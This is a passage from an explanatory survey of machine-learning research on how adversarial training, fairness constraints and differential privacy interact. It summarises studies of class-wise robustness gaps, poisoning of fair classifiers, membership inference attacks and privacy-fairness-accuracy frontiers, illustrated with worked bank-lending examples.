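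Average clean error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%, while the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 17.6 points. Lower average accuracy can't explain most of that growth.

In general, if the classes average −m and +m, the tighter one has standard deviation σ and the other has Kσ, the most accurate boundary is

$$t(m) = -\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,m + K\sqrt{\frac{4m^2}{(K^2-1)^2} + \frac{2\sigma^2\ln K}{K^2-1}}.$$

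An attack of size r, smaller than m, moves the most robust boundary to t(m − r). Xu and colleagues' proof implies that the boundary moves towards the centre of the harder class by at least (K − 1)/(K + 1) times r, so the harder class always gains clean errors and the easier class always loses them. Larger attacks move the boundary further, which fits experiments described in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), where training against larger changes to the inputs produced larger differences between classes.

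The theorem covers only the best linear classifier. Real networks differ in that every class lost clean accuracy on CIFAR10, including the easy ones. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding many weak features that a robust classifier has to ignore, similar to those in Tsipras and colleagues' model. Errors then increase in both classes, but more in the harder one.

Initial difficulty still doesn't explain everything in the table. The ordinary network was almost equally accurate on deer and horses, but adversarial training lowered accuracy by about three times as many points on deer as on horses.

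In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that different network designs had almost the same strong and weak classes on CIFAR10, and that changing the optimizer or the learning-rate schedule made little difference. This suggests that the differences between classes come from the data. They conjecture that a class is weak when another class has very similar features. Their network misclassified cats as dogs about as often as dogs as cats. On CIFAR100, it confused different kinds of people with each other far more often than with reptiles.

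This explanation is compatible with Xu and colleagues' theorem, since classes that overlap have more images near the boundary. But the evidence is correlational, because Benz and colleagues didn't make two classes more alike and then measure how adversarial training affected them.

### Remedies for the weakest class

Xu and colleagues also proposed a remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which further trains a network that has already had adversarial training. FRL splits each class's robust error into clean error and boundary error, which is the share of images that the network labels correctly until an attacker alters them. It measures both on 300 held-out images per class, then adjusts training for any class whose error exceeds the average by more than a tolerance, such as 5 points.

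FRL can adjust training in two ways. Reweighting makes errors on the weak class count more. It works well for clean errors, but when Xu and colleagues put extra weight on the boundary error for deer, the clean error for deer rose. Remargin instead trains the weak class against larger changes, up to 16 steps per colour value, which reduced the boundary error for deer without raising its clean error.

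| Data and method | Average clean accuracy | Worst class | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, adversarial training | 84.5% | 66.2% | 43.6% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR10, FRL with reweighting | 84.0% | 77.5% | 42.4% | 26.7% |
| CIFAR10, FRL with both | 83.0% | 73.2% | 47.3% | 30.5% |
| House numbers, adversarial training | 90.6% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 26.3% |
| House numbers, FRL with both | 92.3% | 87.2% | 56.1% | 36.0% |

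(The paper's figures for cats after adversarial training vary by a point or two, which is why 66.2% here differs from the earlier 65.2%.)

On the house numbers, FRL improved all four measures, so the original network was well inside the Pareto frontier. Some of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than the attention to weak classes. On CIFAR10, FRL was meant to keep the worst class's clean and boundary errors within 5 points of the average, but each still exceeded it by about 9 points.

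Benz and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, which reduced accuracy more. After each pass through the data, they slightly raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the weights of the others. Robust accuracy on cats rose by about 7 points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2% and average clean accuracy fell from 78.9% to 75%, because the method narrowed the gaps mostly by making the stronger classes worse.

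Researchers have kept proposing alternatives. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes balancing both how easily an attacker can push images out of each class and which classes they end up in. Other methods penalize differences between classes or train against whichever class is currently the least robust. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) still called the results unsatisfying.

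In *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025), a newer method significantly improved robust accuracy on cats and deer but slightly reduced it on some of the stronger classes. It also had the lowest variance between classes of all the methods compared, under three kinds of attack. Low variance is encouraging, but it doesn't show how well the weakest class does. RobustBench's rankings don't show this either, because they use average robust accuracy. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes certifying robustness separately for each class.

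### When fairness makes a model easier to attack

Efforts to make a classifier fairer can also make it less robust. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied nearly the same two-class model, but added a classifier that must have equal error rates on both classes. In the example with cars and cats, its boundary is at −0.67:

| Boundary | Clean error, cars | Clean error, cats | Error under attack, cars | Error under attack, cats | Average error under attack |
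|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal clean errors (−0.67) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 36.9% | 20.2% | 28.6% |
| Most accurate (−0.34) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Most robust (0.24) | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 23.0% |

The fair classifier reduces errors on cats by moving its boundary towards the cars. The cars are tightly packed, so this puts many of them within the attacker's reach. Tran and colleagues prove that, for the range of attacks and spreads they consider, no boundary between the cat and car averages is closer to the data, on average, than the fair one. They report the same pattern in neural networks on several image tasks.

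They conclude that fairness and robustness can't be achieved together in this problem, by which they mean that no single boundary is best for both. In the example, equalizing clean errors lowers robust accuracy by 3.3 points compared with the most accurate boundary, which a developer might accept. The result also depends on measuring fairness with unaltered images. Under attack, the boundary that equalizes clean errors leaves a gap of nearly 17 points, while the most accurate boundary happens to have almost none.

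*On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reports a different weakness, to poisoned training data instead of altered inputs. Equalized odds gives a small group's error rates as much influence as a large group's, so a few false records in the small group can have a large effect.

Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 borrowers and can classify them all correctly. Group A has 5,000 good borrowers and 4,000 defaulters, while group B has 40 good borrowers and 960 defaulters. An attacker adds 40 records that look exactly like group B's defaulters but are labeled "repaid". Without a fairness constraint, the classifier can ignore these records and still classify every real borrower correctly.

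The classifier can't ignore the 40 false records if it must satisfy equalized odds exactly. If it refuses them, it appears to approve only half of group B's good borrowers, so it must refuse 2,500 good borrowers in group A to match. Approving them would be worse, because the classifier would also have to approve group B's real defaulters and then group A's. The false records therefore reduce accuracy on real borrowers from 100% to 75%. Allowing the groups' rates to differ by 10 points would still leave more than 1,800 mistakes.

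The attack also makes the classifier unfair. Among real borrowers who are good risks, it now approves everyone in group B but only half of group A, even though it satisfies equalized odds on the poisoned records.

Chang and colleagues observed both effects in experiments with several fairness algorithms and datasets. The damage grew as they tightened the fairness requirement, and some of it occurred even when the attacker could only choose which genuine records to include. In these attacks, the attacker mainly uses the small group to damage the model, and much of the lost accuracy falls on the majority. Cresswell nonetheless cites this work as evidence that fairness interventions can make underrepresented groups themselves easier to attack.

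### From object classes to groups of people

Findings about gaps between image classes don't carry over directly to gaps between groups of people. All images in a class share one correct label, so moving the boundary between cats and cars reduces errors on one class and increases them on the other. A group of loan applicants usually includes both people who would repay and people who would default, so moving a bank's approval threshold changes the number of wrongful rejections and wrongful approvals in every group.

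A gap in error rates between labels can still become a gap between groups if the groups have different proportions of each label. Suppose good borrowers' scores are distributed like the cats' feature and defaulters' like the cars', in both groups. If 80% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, the most accurate boundary gives error rates of 10.6% for A and 8.5% for B. The robust boundary gives 15.4% and 10.1%, so the accuracy gap grows from 2.2 points to 5.3. Adversarial training therefore makes this bank less fair if fairness means equal accuracy, but not if it means equalized odds. Equalized odds holds under both boundaries because good borrowers have the same error rate in either group, and so do defaulters.

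Robustness can also differ between groups whose accuracy is the same. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, measure this difference for a group G as

$$\Big|\Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \in G] - \Pr[d(x) > \tau \mid x \notin G]\Big|,$$

where d(x) is the distance from a correctly classified input x to the nearest decision boundary, and τ is the size of the attack. In one of their illustrations, a classifier labels everyone correctly, but an attacker can flip its decision for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Fairness measures based only on ordinary decisions would miss this.

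No one can calculate the distance exactly for a neural network, so the researchers estimated it with attacks, which give an upper limit, and randomized smoothing, which gives a lower one. In almost every case they tested, including two sets of face photographs with labels such as race and gender, some groups were less robust than others. They attribute this to both the data and the complicated boundaries that networks learn. These results are good evidence that robustness differs between groups of people, but they don't establish that adversarial training widens the difference.

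Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) studied the reverse effect, of fairness on robustness, in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*. They tested four types of model on eight datasets about people, including mortgage applications and medical spending, and reweighted the training records to bring the groups' rates of favourable decisions closer together. After reweighting, an attacker tended to need a smaller change to flip a decision, sometimes much smaller, but in a few cases needed a larger one. They estimated robustness from only 20 records per run, so individual results are uncertain.

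Other work suggests that the conflict depends on the intervention. Cresswell reports that Sun and colleagues, in *Towards Fair and Robust Classification* (2022), found that carefully chosen changes can support both fairness and robustness. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) considers attacks on a classifier's fairness as well as attacks on its accuracy. Using data on income, re-arrest, credit and faces, it argues that defences against the two kinds of attack can reinforce each other.

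## Do fairness constraints and adversarial training expose training data?

Fairness constraints and adversarial training can both expose training data, because either can make a model fit some records more closely than ordinary training would. Some researchers found that fairness constraints increase leakage, while others found that they reduce it. Much of this apparent conflict arises because some methods make the model memorize particular records, while others help it learn patterns that also hold for new people.

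### Guessing who was in the training data

A membership inference attack can use a model's loss instead of its confidence. An attacker who has a past borrower's full record trains imitation models to find the loss threshold that best separates training records from others, say 0.2. If the bank's classifier has a loss below 0.2 on her record, he guesses that the record was in the training data, because the classifier fits it better than it fits most unseen records.

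Researchers usually test such an attack on equal numbers of members and non-members and report its accuracy. This average can hide a serious leak. In an invented example, two attacks each face 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Members it labels "member" | 550 | 101 |
| Non-members it labels "member" | 450 | 1 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 55% |
| Share of its "member" guesses that are right | 55% | 99% |

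The first attack reveals almost nothing about anyone, while the second identifies 101 people with near certainty. A better measure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, which is the share of members the attacker finds when the threshold is strict enough to wrongly flag only, say, 0.1% of non-members. At that threshold, the second attack finds 10.1% of members, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports this measure alongside accuracy, following a recommendation by Carlini and colleagues.

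Carlini and colleagues also designed a stronger attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which allows for some records being harder to fit than others. A beekeeper who works abroad half the year might get 30% confidence from models trained without her record and 80% from models trained with it. A common threshold of 90% would miss her. LiRA trains imitation models with and without her record, fits a normal curve to the scores in each case, and computes

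$$\Lambda = \frac{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}})}{p(s \mid \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}})},$$

where s is the score she gets from the bank's classifier, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. A large Λ means that her score is much more typical of models trained on her record.

Even a strong attack can miss exposed records. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) describes records that weaker attacks miss but a stronger attack identifies on most models. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) reports that different attacks tend to expose different parts of the training data. A defence that stops one attack may therefore leave other people's records exposed to another. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that an attack's overall accuracy can severely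 underestimate the risk, and proposes a risk score for each record.

### Fairness constraints that lead to memorization

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (Chang and Shokri, 2021) compares ordinary models with models that had to satisfy equalized odds on their training data to within 0.1 percentage points. It splits people by group and true label, and gives each of the four subgroups its own loss threshold.

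The experiments began with 2,500 artificial records, half of them for training. The smallest subgroup had only about 25 training records, and an ordinary neural network was least accurate on it. Adding a fairness constraint raised training accuracy on this subgroup from 47.8% to 81.2%, but accuracy on new records rose only from 41.6% to 53.8%. Attack accuracy on the subgroup rose from 60.7% to 68.3%, while attack accuracy on the other three subgroups changed by less than two points.

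A bank's records can produce the same effect. Suppose ten defaulters in group B have little in common, and an ordinary classifier recognizes only four of them. If equalized odds requires it to recognize eight, and no general pattern distinguishes them from good borrowers, it can do so only by making exceptions for individuals. A decision tree might add a rule for people who earn 31 thousand dollars, hold two credit cards and have spent five years in their job. The rule fits one past borrower but rarely helps classify new applicants. The classifier then has a low loss on the ten training records and a high loss on similar people outside the data, and the attacker looks for this difference.

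Memorizing exceptions also does little to improve fairness on new records. On the artificial data, the largest gap in error rates shrank to 0.1 percentage points on the training records but was still 27.5 points on new ones.

The attack accuracies for such a small subgroup are probably too high, because Chang and Shokri chose the threshold that worked best after seeing which examples were members. If they did this separately for every trained model, an attack on 25 members and 25 non-members would score about 58% on average even if the model leaked nothing. The increase in accuracy is more reliable than the accuracies themselves, because the same bias affects both models. Attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup also rose, from 52.9% to 60.8%, when they used a single threshold for everyone, which can inflate the results much less.

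They then trained decision trees on real bank marketing, re-arrest and law school records, with race, gender or age as the protected attribute. In all five comparisons, the constraint increased leakage about the subgroup that the ordinary model classified worst, by between 2 and 11 points. The largest increase came from the law school data with race as the protected attribute:

| Subgroup | Share of records | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new records | Attack accuracy |
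|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger race group, negative label | 2.7% | 43.4% → 54.3% | 10.8% → 11.8% | 71.1% → 81.8% |
| Smaller race group, negative label | 2.3% | 70.1% → 54.5% | 28.6% → 23.3% | 72.6% → 74.5% |
| Smaller race group, positive label | 13.5% | 99.0% → 99.6% | 92.2% → 94.0% | 54.1% → 55.5% |
| Larger race group, positive label | 81.5% | 99.8% → 99.7% | 98.6% → 98.1% | 51.0% → 51.5% |

In the first row, the subgroup's training accuracy rose by 11 points but its accuracy on new records rose by only one, so it lost privacy for almost no benefit. Its members belong to the larger race group. The fairness constraint exposed them because they were few and hard to classify, and people can be both without belonging to a disadvantaged group.

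Memorization also requires a model with enough capacity. For the same subgroup, the constraint raised attack accuracy by about 2 points with trees limited to 5 levels and by 11 points with 10 levels. With 15 levels, it raised attack accuracy from 87.4% to 95.5%.

Some of the increase in the tree experiments may not come from the fairness constraint. On the re-arrest data with race as the protected attribute, training accuracy was 78.7% for the constrained models and 72.4% for the ordinary ones. A constraint alone wouldn't normally improve the fit. The fairness algorithm produces a randomized classifier that can combine several trees, so that classifier may have had more capacity to memorize.

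Chang and Shokri also tested a method that adjusts an ordinary model's decisions after training. On the artificial data, this reduced attack accuracy on the smallest subgroup from 63.9% to 55.0%. The method equalized the error rates by lowering training accuracy for people with the same label in the other group from 85.6% to 48.4%. It therefore didn't need to fit the small subgroup any better. This shows that equalized odds doesn't always increase leakage.

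### Fair models that resist standard attacks

Tian and colleagues found that fairness methods usually protected neural networks against existing attacks. In their main example, a network detected smiles in celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute. Training it on blends of images of men and women reduced their measure of the gap in error rates from 21.7 to 5.6 and raised accuracy from 87.6% to 90.5%. A simple attack's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 53.2%.

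The fairness method lowered the network's confidence on most training images, which made them harder to distinguish from unseen ones. Tian and colleagues found that the simple attack also weakened with four other types of fairness method, including reweighting and explicit constraints.

They then designed an attack that uses the outputs of both the original network and its fairer replacement. The fairness method changes the network's confidence more on training images than on other images, so the size and direction of the change help reveal whether an image was in the training data. An attacker could obtain both outputs by querying an online service before and after its owner corrects a bias, and might report the bias to prompt the correction.

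| Attack on the smile detector | Ordinary model only | Fair model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple attack, accuracy | 59.8% | 53.2% | 60.6% |
| LiRA, accuracy | 51.5% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| LiRA, members found at a 0.1% false positive rate | 0.6% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

At this strict setting, the two-model attack finds 12 members for every non-member it wrongly flags, assuming equal numbers of members and non-members. The simple attack on the ordinary model finds no members, although it has higher accuracy than either LiRA attack on a single model. The absolute risk is still small, since about 99% of members go undetected.

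The two-model attack shows that replacing a biased model with a fair one can leak information, but not that the fair model leaks more by itself. Any second model trained on the same records might help an attacker, so these figures don't isolate the effect of fairness. A developer who releases only the fair model avoids this attack. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) extends the attack to guessing a person's sensitive attribute, and reports that standard attacks do worse after fairness interventions.

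These findings are compatible with Chang and Shokri's. The blended images made the smile detector less confident on its training data and more accurate on new data, whereas the constraint on the law school trees mainly improved their fit to a few training records. Reporting also matters because Tian and colleagues' main figures average over everyone. A constraint that exposes 2.7% of people while slightly protecting the rest would lower that average.

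Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, tested five fairness methods on six real datasets and on artificial data like Chang and Shokri's, using a version of LiRA for each subgroup. They conclude that whether fairness methods increase leakage depends on the method, the model and the size of the subgroup. One method that reduced leakage for some subgroups enforces constraints during training, much like the method that increased leakage in Chang and Shokri's tests. Suleymanov and colleagues limited the depth of their random forests and stopped training their neural networks early, which may have reduced memorization.

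This is good evidence against a general conflict between group fairness and privacy, but it isn't a worst-case test. The attack fits one pair of curves to a whole subgroup instead of one pair to each record, and a subgroup's risk is defined as average attack accuracy, so a few highly exposed people could still go unnoticed.

### Fitting the neighbourhood of every training image

The evidence on adversarial training is more consistent. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* tested six methods for training robust models, and each of them increased leakage on at least one dataset. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two attacks, with robust models trained by Mądry and colleagues' method:

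| Data | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 57.4% | 75.7% |
| Yale Face (portraits) | 55.9% | 68.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 57.1% | 64.5% |
| Smartphone motion sensors | 55.4% | 60.1% |

Adversarial training teaches a network to classify every permitted alteration of a cat photograph as a cat. If the photograph is close to some dog photographs, the boundary between cats and dogs has to bend around all of these alterations. Without the photograph in the training data, the boundary might run straight through them. The photograph therefore influences the network more than it would in ordinary training.

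An attacker can exploit this by slightly altering a photograph and checking the network's confidence in the correct label. Confidence usually stays high for a training image, because the network was trained to classify slightly altered versions of it correctly, but often falls for a new one.

Song, Shokri and Mittal checked the first part of this explanation by retraining CIFAR10 networks without selected images, ten at a time. Across 60 images, removing an image generally changed the robust network's confidence in it more than the ordinary network's. Attack accuracy also rose with the size of the neighbourhood, from 66.5% when training allowed changes of up to 2 steps per colour value to 72.4% with 4 steps and 75.7% with 8.

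Ordinary overfitting is the rival explanation for the leakage, but the gap in clean accuracy between training and new images can't explain most of it by itself. Robust networks usually have lower clean accuracy on new images, and any model that does much better on training data than on new data is easy to attack. On CIFAR10, the robust network correctly labels 99.99% of unaltered training images and 87.25% of new ones. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network labeled an unaltered image correctly would therefore be about 56% accurate, far below the actual attack's 75.7%.

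The gap in robust accuracy can explain the leakage. The same network correctly labels 96.1% of training images after they have been adversarially altered, and 46.6% of new images altered the same way. An attacker who guessed "member" whenever the network labelled the altered image correctly would be right 74.7% of the time, almost as good as the best result in the table. Adversarial training protects the neighbourhoods of training images, and leakage is high when that protection doesn't extend to new images, so increased influence and overfitting are not really competing explanations.

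An experiment with 10,000 CIFAR10 images separates the two kinds of overfitting more clearly. Training against very small changes, of up to a quarter of a step, slightly narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between training and new images, from 28.0 to 26.9 points. Yet the accuracy of the simple confidence attack rose from 71.5% to 76.1%, whereas the change in ordinary overfitting alone should have lowered it slightly.

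If poor generalization of robustness causes the leak, better generalization should reduce it. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the network's internal scores for altered and unaltered images similar. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy on new images from 68.1% to 78.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 90.9% to 87.0%. Attack accuracy fell from 64.5% to 51.5%, which was below the ordinary network's. On the portraits, attack accuracy fell only from 68.8% to 63.1%, still above the ordinary network's 55.9%.

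Robust models that fit even their training data poorly also leaked little about it. Three methods that train against a proven upper limit on the loss produced Fashion-MNIST models with attack accuracies below 53%, but these models were only 74% to 86% accurate on unperturbed inputs.

Adversarial training therefore tends to increase leakage, but a model can be robust without leaking more. More training images improve robust accuracy on new inputs, so they should also reduce this kind of leakage. The best recent CIFAR10 networks, which were trained on millions of synthetic images, would be a good test of this. Song and colleagues measured only average attack accuracy, so it would also be useful to test the attacks at a strict false positive rate.

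### Who is most exposed

Leakage from the robust CIFAR10 network varied widely between classes. The simple confidence attack, with a separate threshold for each class, was 90.4% accurate on cats and 63.6% accurate on cars. Adversarially trained networks also tend to be least accurate on cats, so accuracy, robustness and privacy are all poor for the same class.

Suleymanov and colleagues found higher leakage for minority subgroups across their datasets and give an approximate explanation. If a model learns about a group mostly from that group's own records, removing record i changes its score by roughly

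$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n_g}\, \nabla s_i^{\top} H_g^{-1} \nabla \ell_i,$$

where n_g is the number of training records from the group, s_i is the model's score for the record, ℓ_i is its loss and H_g is the curvature of the group's average loss. Other things being equal, a record from a group of 20 has a hundred times as much influence as one from a group of 2,000.

The formula explains why small groups are often exposed. The groups in CIFAR10 are all the same size, so the gradient term matters more there, and images that are hard to classify produce larger gradients. The formula also shows why giving a small group more weight has an uncertain effect on privacy. The weight multiplies each record's influence, but the gradients shrink if the model then classifies the group well.

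Kulynych and colleagues, as summarized by Suleymanov and colleagues, define a subgroup's vulnerability more generally, as the distance between the distributions of some model output for people in the subgroup who were in the training data and those who were not. The subgroup can still be vulnerable when both sets of people have the same average loss, if their losses are distributed differently, for instance because the model has memorized a few people.

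### What differential privacy changes

The cap that differential privacy puts on attack accuracy has a counterpart for the true positive rate. For any attack on an (ε, δ)-differentially private model,

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

With ε = 0.85 and a negligible δ, an attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.23% of members.

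Tian and colleagues used DP-SGD with ε = 0.85 to protect the smile detector. The accuracy of the simple two-model attack fell from 60.6% to 53.4%. The LiRA version found 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, no better than guessing. However, a developer who releases two models has to count the privacy loss from both. If each has an ε of 0.85, simple addition gives a total of 1.7, and the cap on attack accuracy rises from 70% to about 85%.

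Differential privacy also lowers accuracy, often more for small groups. Suleymanov and colleagues report that it reliably reduced leakage in their tests, which included neural networks with ε = 8 and random forests with ε between 1 and 50. Accuracy remained acceptable for some subgroups but fell to nearly random guessing for others, often underrepresented ones.

*Privacy for All* (2020) points out that differential privacy limits how much privacy each person can lose but allows actual losses below that limit to differ between groups. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences.

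The standard calculation assumes that every record's gradient is as long as the clipping threshold at every step. Many gradients are shorter, and the same noise hides them better. Yu and colleagues tracked gradient lengths during training and used them to calculate a separate ε for each record. This guarantee applies to the training run that took place, instead of every possible run.

On CIFAR10, the overall guarantee was ε = 7.8. Values for individual images ranged from 1.0 to 7.8, and about 35% reached the maximum. The average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for cars, the class with the highest. In a task that predicted gender from face photographs, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the race with the lowest accuracy than for the race with the highest.

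Records with a higher final loss generally had a higher ε, because records that are hard to fit keep producing large gradients. Yu and colleagues also ran membership attacks and found that differences in ε reflected differences in actual risk. They warn that giving more weight to badly served groups, a common fairness remedy, would widen the privacy gap. The stated guarantee would still protect everyone, but the remedy would reduce protection beyond that guarantee, which easily classified groups have and badly served groups may not.

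A developer could respond by collecting more data from the groups with high values of ε. Publishing all the values would leak information, because they depend on private records. But Yu and colleagues prove that telling each person only their own value doesn't weaken anyone else's protection.

Group averages can still miss the people at greatest risk. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) examined synthetic text from language models trained on private documents. Without differential privacy, most records in the subgroups showed some sign of having been in the training data. With it, the overall risk changed, and the remaining risk was concentrated in a small share of records. The paper calls this finding suggestive rather than conclusive. The records' attributes did not predict well which ones would be most exposed, so the paper recommends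 auditing each release instead of keeping a fixed list of people at high risk.

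## What happens when three or more properties are required at once

A bank may be able to meet any two requirements but not all three. It can be private and fair by approving everyone, private and accurate if it has enough records, and accurate and fair (by equal opportunity) if it has a perfect predictor. But Agarwal's theorem shows that no training procedure can be purely private, fair in every output and more accurate than a constant classifier at once.

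A remedy for two properties can damage a third. Giving more weight to badly served groups makes accuracy more equal across groups, but Yu and colleagues warn that it weakens privacy for people in the badly served groups. Chai, Jang and colleagues point out in *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* that a seemingly fair model can treat groups very differently when its inputs change too slightly to notice.

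### Noise that hides attackers

Requiring two properties together can cost much more than the sum of their separate costs. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, describe a lower bound for n users who jointly estimate the average of their data, which has d dimensions. Each user adds noise before sending anything, so nobody has to trust a central party. This strict arrangement is called local differential privacy. A share η of the users may send whatever they like. If G² is the variance among honest users, the expected squared error is at least of the order of

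$$\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2 n} + \eta G^2,$$

leaving aside logarithms. The second term is the cost of privacy alone, and the third is the cost of robustness alone. The first appears only when the system needs both. Together, the first and third terms equal η(G² + 1/ε²), so the noise acts like extra disagreement among honest users, behind which malicious users can hide.

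Suppose 100,000 users estimate an average in ten dimensions, 1% of them are malicious, ε is 1 and G² is 0.01. Up to constant factors, requiring privacy alone adds 0.0001 to the error, and so does requiring robustness alone. Requiring both adds about 0.01, roughly fifty times the sum of the two separate increases.

Hopkins and colleagues found that privacy and resistance to poisoning support each other, but in their setting a trusted party sees the true records and adds noise only to the result. Here, noise is added to the records before anyone can check them for suspicious data.

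Computing time is a further obstacle. The first method to match the bound takes time that grows exponentially with the number of malicious users, and its designers tested it with seven users and 69 parameters. A later method avoids the exponential growth but still needs time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which means at least 10²¹ operations for a network with ten million parameters. Allouah and colleagues conclude that no system can be robust, private and efficient against worst-case attackers. The bound proves the loss of accuracy, but their conclusion about computing time is based on the algorithms known so far.

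### A frontier for privacy, parity and accuracy

*Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) measured privacy, demographic parity and accuracy together. Its main method, FairPATE, extends a privacy technique based on voting. A bank using that technique splits its private records into, say, 100 parts and trains a separate "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for public records. A past borrower's record influences only one teacher, so it can change only one vote on each public record, and noise added to the counts hides that change. The bank accepts the leading label only if its noisy count is high enough, because a near-unanimous vote reveals less about any one teacher. It then trains a "student" model on the labelled public records and releases only the student.

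FairPATE also withholds labels that would violate parity. Suppose the bank tolerates a gap of 10 percentage points. The teachers have labelled 100 people in each group, predicting that 60 in group A and 50 in group B will repay. Predicting repayment for one more person in group A would raise its rate to 61 out of 101, or 60.4%, and widen the gap to 10.4 points, so FairPATE withholds that label. The student applies the same check after deployment, so it leaves some cases undecided.

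Yaghini and colleagues combined the two checks because fixing one property after the other wastes something in either order. If the bank first balances its records by discarding some of them, one borrower's record can affect which others it keeps. For two groups and one such balancing method, private training with parameter ε then guarantees only K_γ ε, where γ is the tolerated gap and

$$K_\gamma = 2 + \left\lceil \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil.$$

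The factor is 2 for exact parity and 3 for any tolerance up to one third. The theorem sets an upper limit on leakage but doesn't prove that leakage actually doubles. The noise can also flip predictions and undo the parity. If the bank instead obtains private labels first and then discards some for fairness, it has already used part of its privacy budget on the discarded labels.

The table compares four methods at a gap of one percentage point. The task was to predict gender from face photographs, with race as the sensitive attribute.

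| Fairness step | ε | Accuracy on answered photographs | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the teachers' vote (FairPATE) | 8.65 | 83.8% | 78% |
| After the vote, by discarding labels | 10.0 | 82.6% | 82% |
| After the vote, by a penalty on the student | 10.0 | 81.4% | 74% |
| During DP-SGD, by a penalty | 8.0 | 81.2% | 72% |

FairPATE beats the penalty on the student on every measure. Discarding labels afterwards is less accurate than FairPATE but answers more photographs, so neither method is better overall if unanswered cases count. The same was true for coloured digits, where FairPATE was 85.6% accurate and answered 62% of cases, while discarding labels afterwards was 80.9% accurate and answered 69%. The finding that successive fixes miss the frontier is therefore much less clear when unanswered cases count, as they would for a bank, which often can't leave an applicant without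 a decision.

Yaghini and colleagues attribute FairPATE's advantage partly to the privacy budget it saves by refusing to release some labels. But FairPATE must find the noisy winner of a vote before it can detect a violation of parity, so refusing for that reason may not use less of the budget than answering. The values of ε in the table are also too high for the formal guarantee to offer much protection.

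At a stricter ε of 3, loosening the tolerated gap from 5 to 10 points raised the share of answered photographs from 84% to 89% and accuracy by 1.5 points. Yaghini and colleagues want public decision makers, rather than engineers, to choose between such options. The frontiers varied between datasets but were similar for two sets of face photographs with the same task. A regulator might therefore estimate the trade-offs without seeing a company's private data.

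### A game between a builder and two regulators

In practice, no single decision maker may control every property. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, model a company that builds a classifier and two regulators, one for privacy and one for fairness. If the regulators move first, they announce the largest ε and the largest gap γ they will accept. The company releases a model, and each regulator fines it in proportion to any excess. The company then minimizes

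$$\text{error} + \lambda_f C_f \max(0, \hat\gamma - \gamma) + \lambda_p C_p \max(0, \hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon),$$

where γ̂ and ε̂ are the measured values, C sets the size of each fine and λ converts fines into an equivalent amount of error. The game repeats, so the regulators can adjust the fines.

Suppose that lowering ε from 8 to the limit of 3 would reduce the model's accuracy by two points. If the fine for each unit above the limit is as bad for the company as losing 0.3 points of accuracy, the total is equivalent to 1.5 points, so the company keeps ε at 8 and pays the fine. At 0.5 points per unit, the total is 2.5, so the company complies. Much higher fines might lead it not to build the model.

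To simulate the game, the researchers train many models in advance, calculate a frontier and restrict every player to points on it. This excludes outcomes that would leave both the company and a regulator worse off than necessary. In a gender classification task, regulators who announced their limits first could enforce an ε 4.0 lower on average.

The benefit of such a reduction depends on the starting point. Lowering ε from 5 to 1 reduces the cap on a membership attack's success from 99.3% to 73%, but lowering it from 10 to 6 leaves the cap above 99%. The simulation assumes that the regulator can estimate ε, which Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge is difficult without access to the training procedure. Their result supports setting limits early, but it comes from simulated players, not real regulators.

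### Predicting side effects

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) looked for a way to predict the side effects of defences, because testing every defence against every risk takes a lot of work. They conjecture that most side effects come from overfitting and memorization, which also make some fair and robust models leak their training data.

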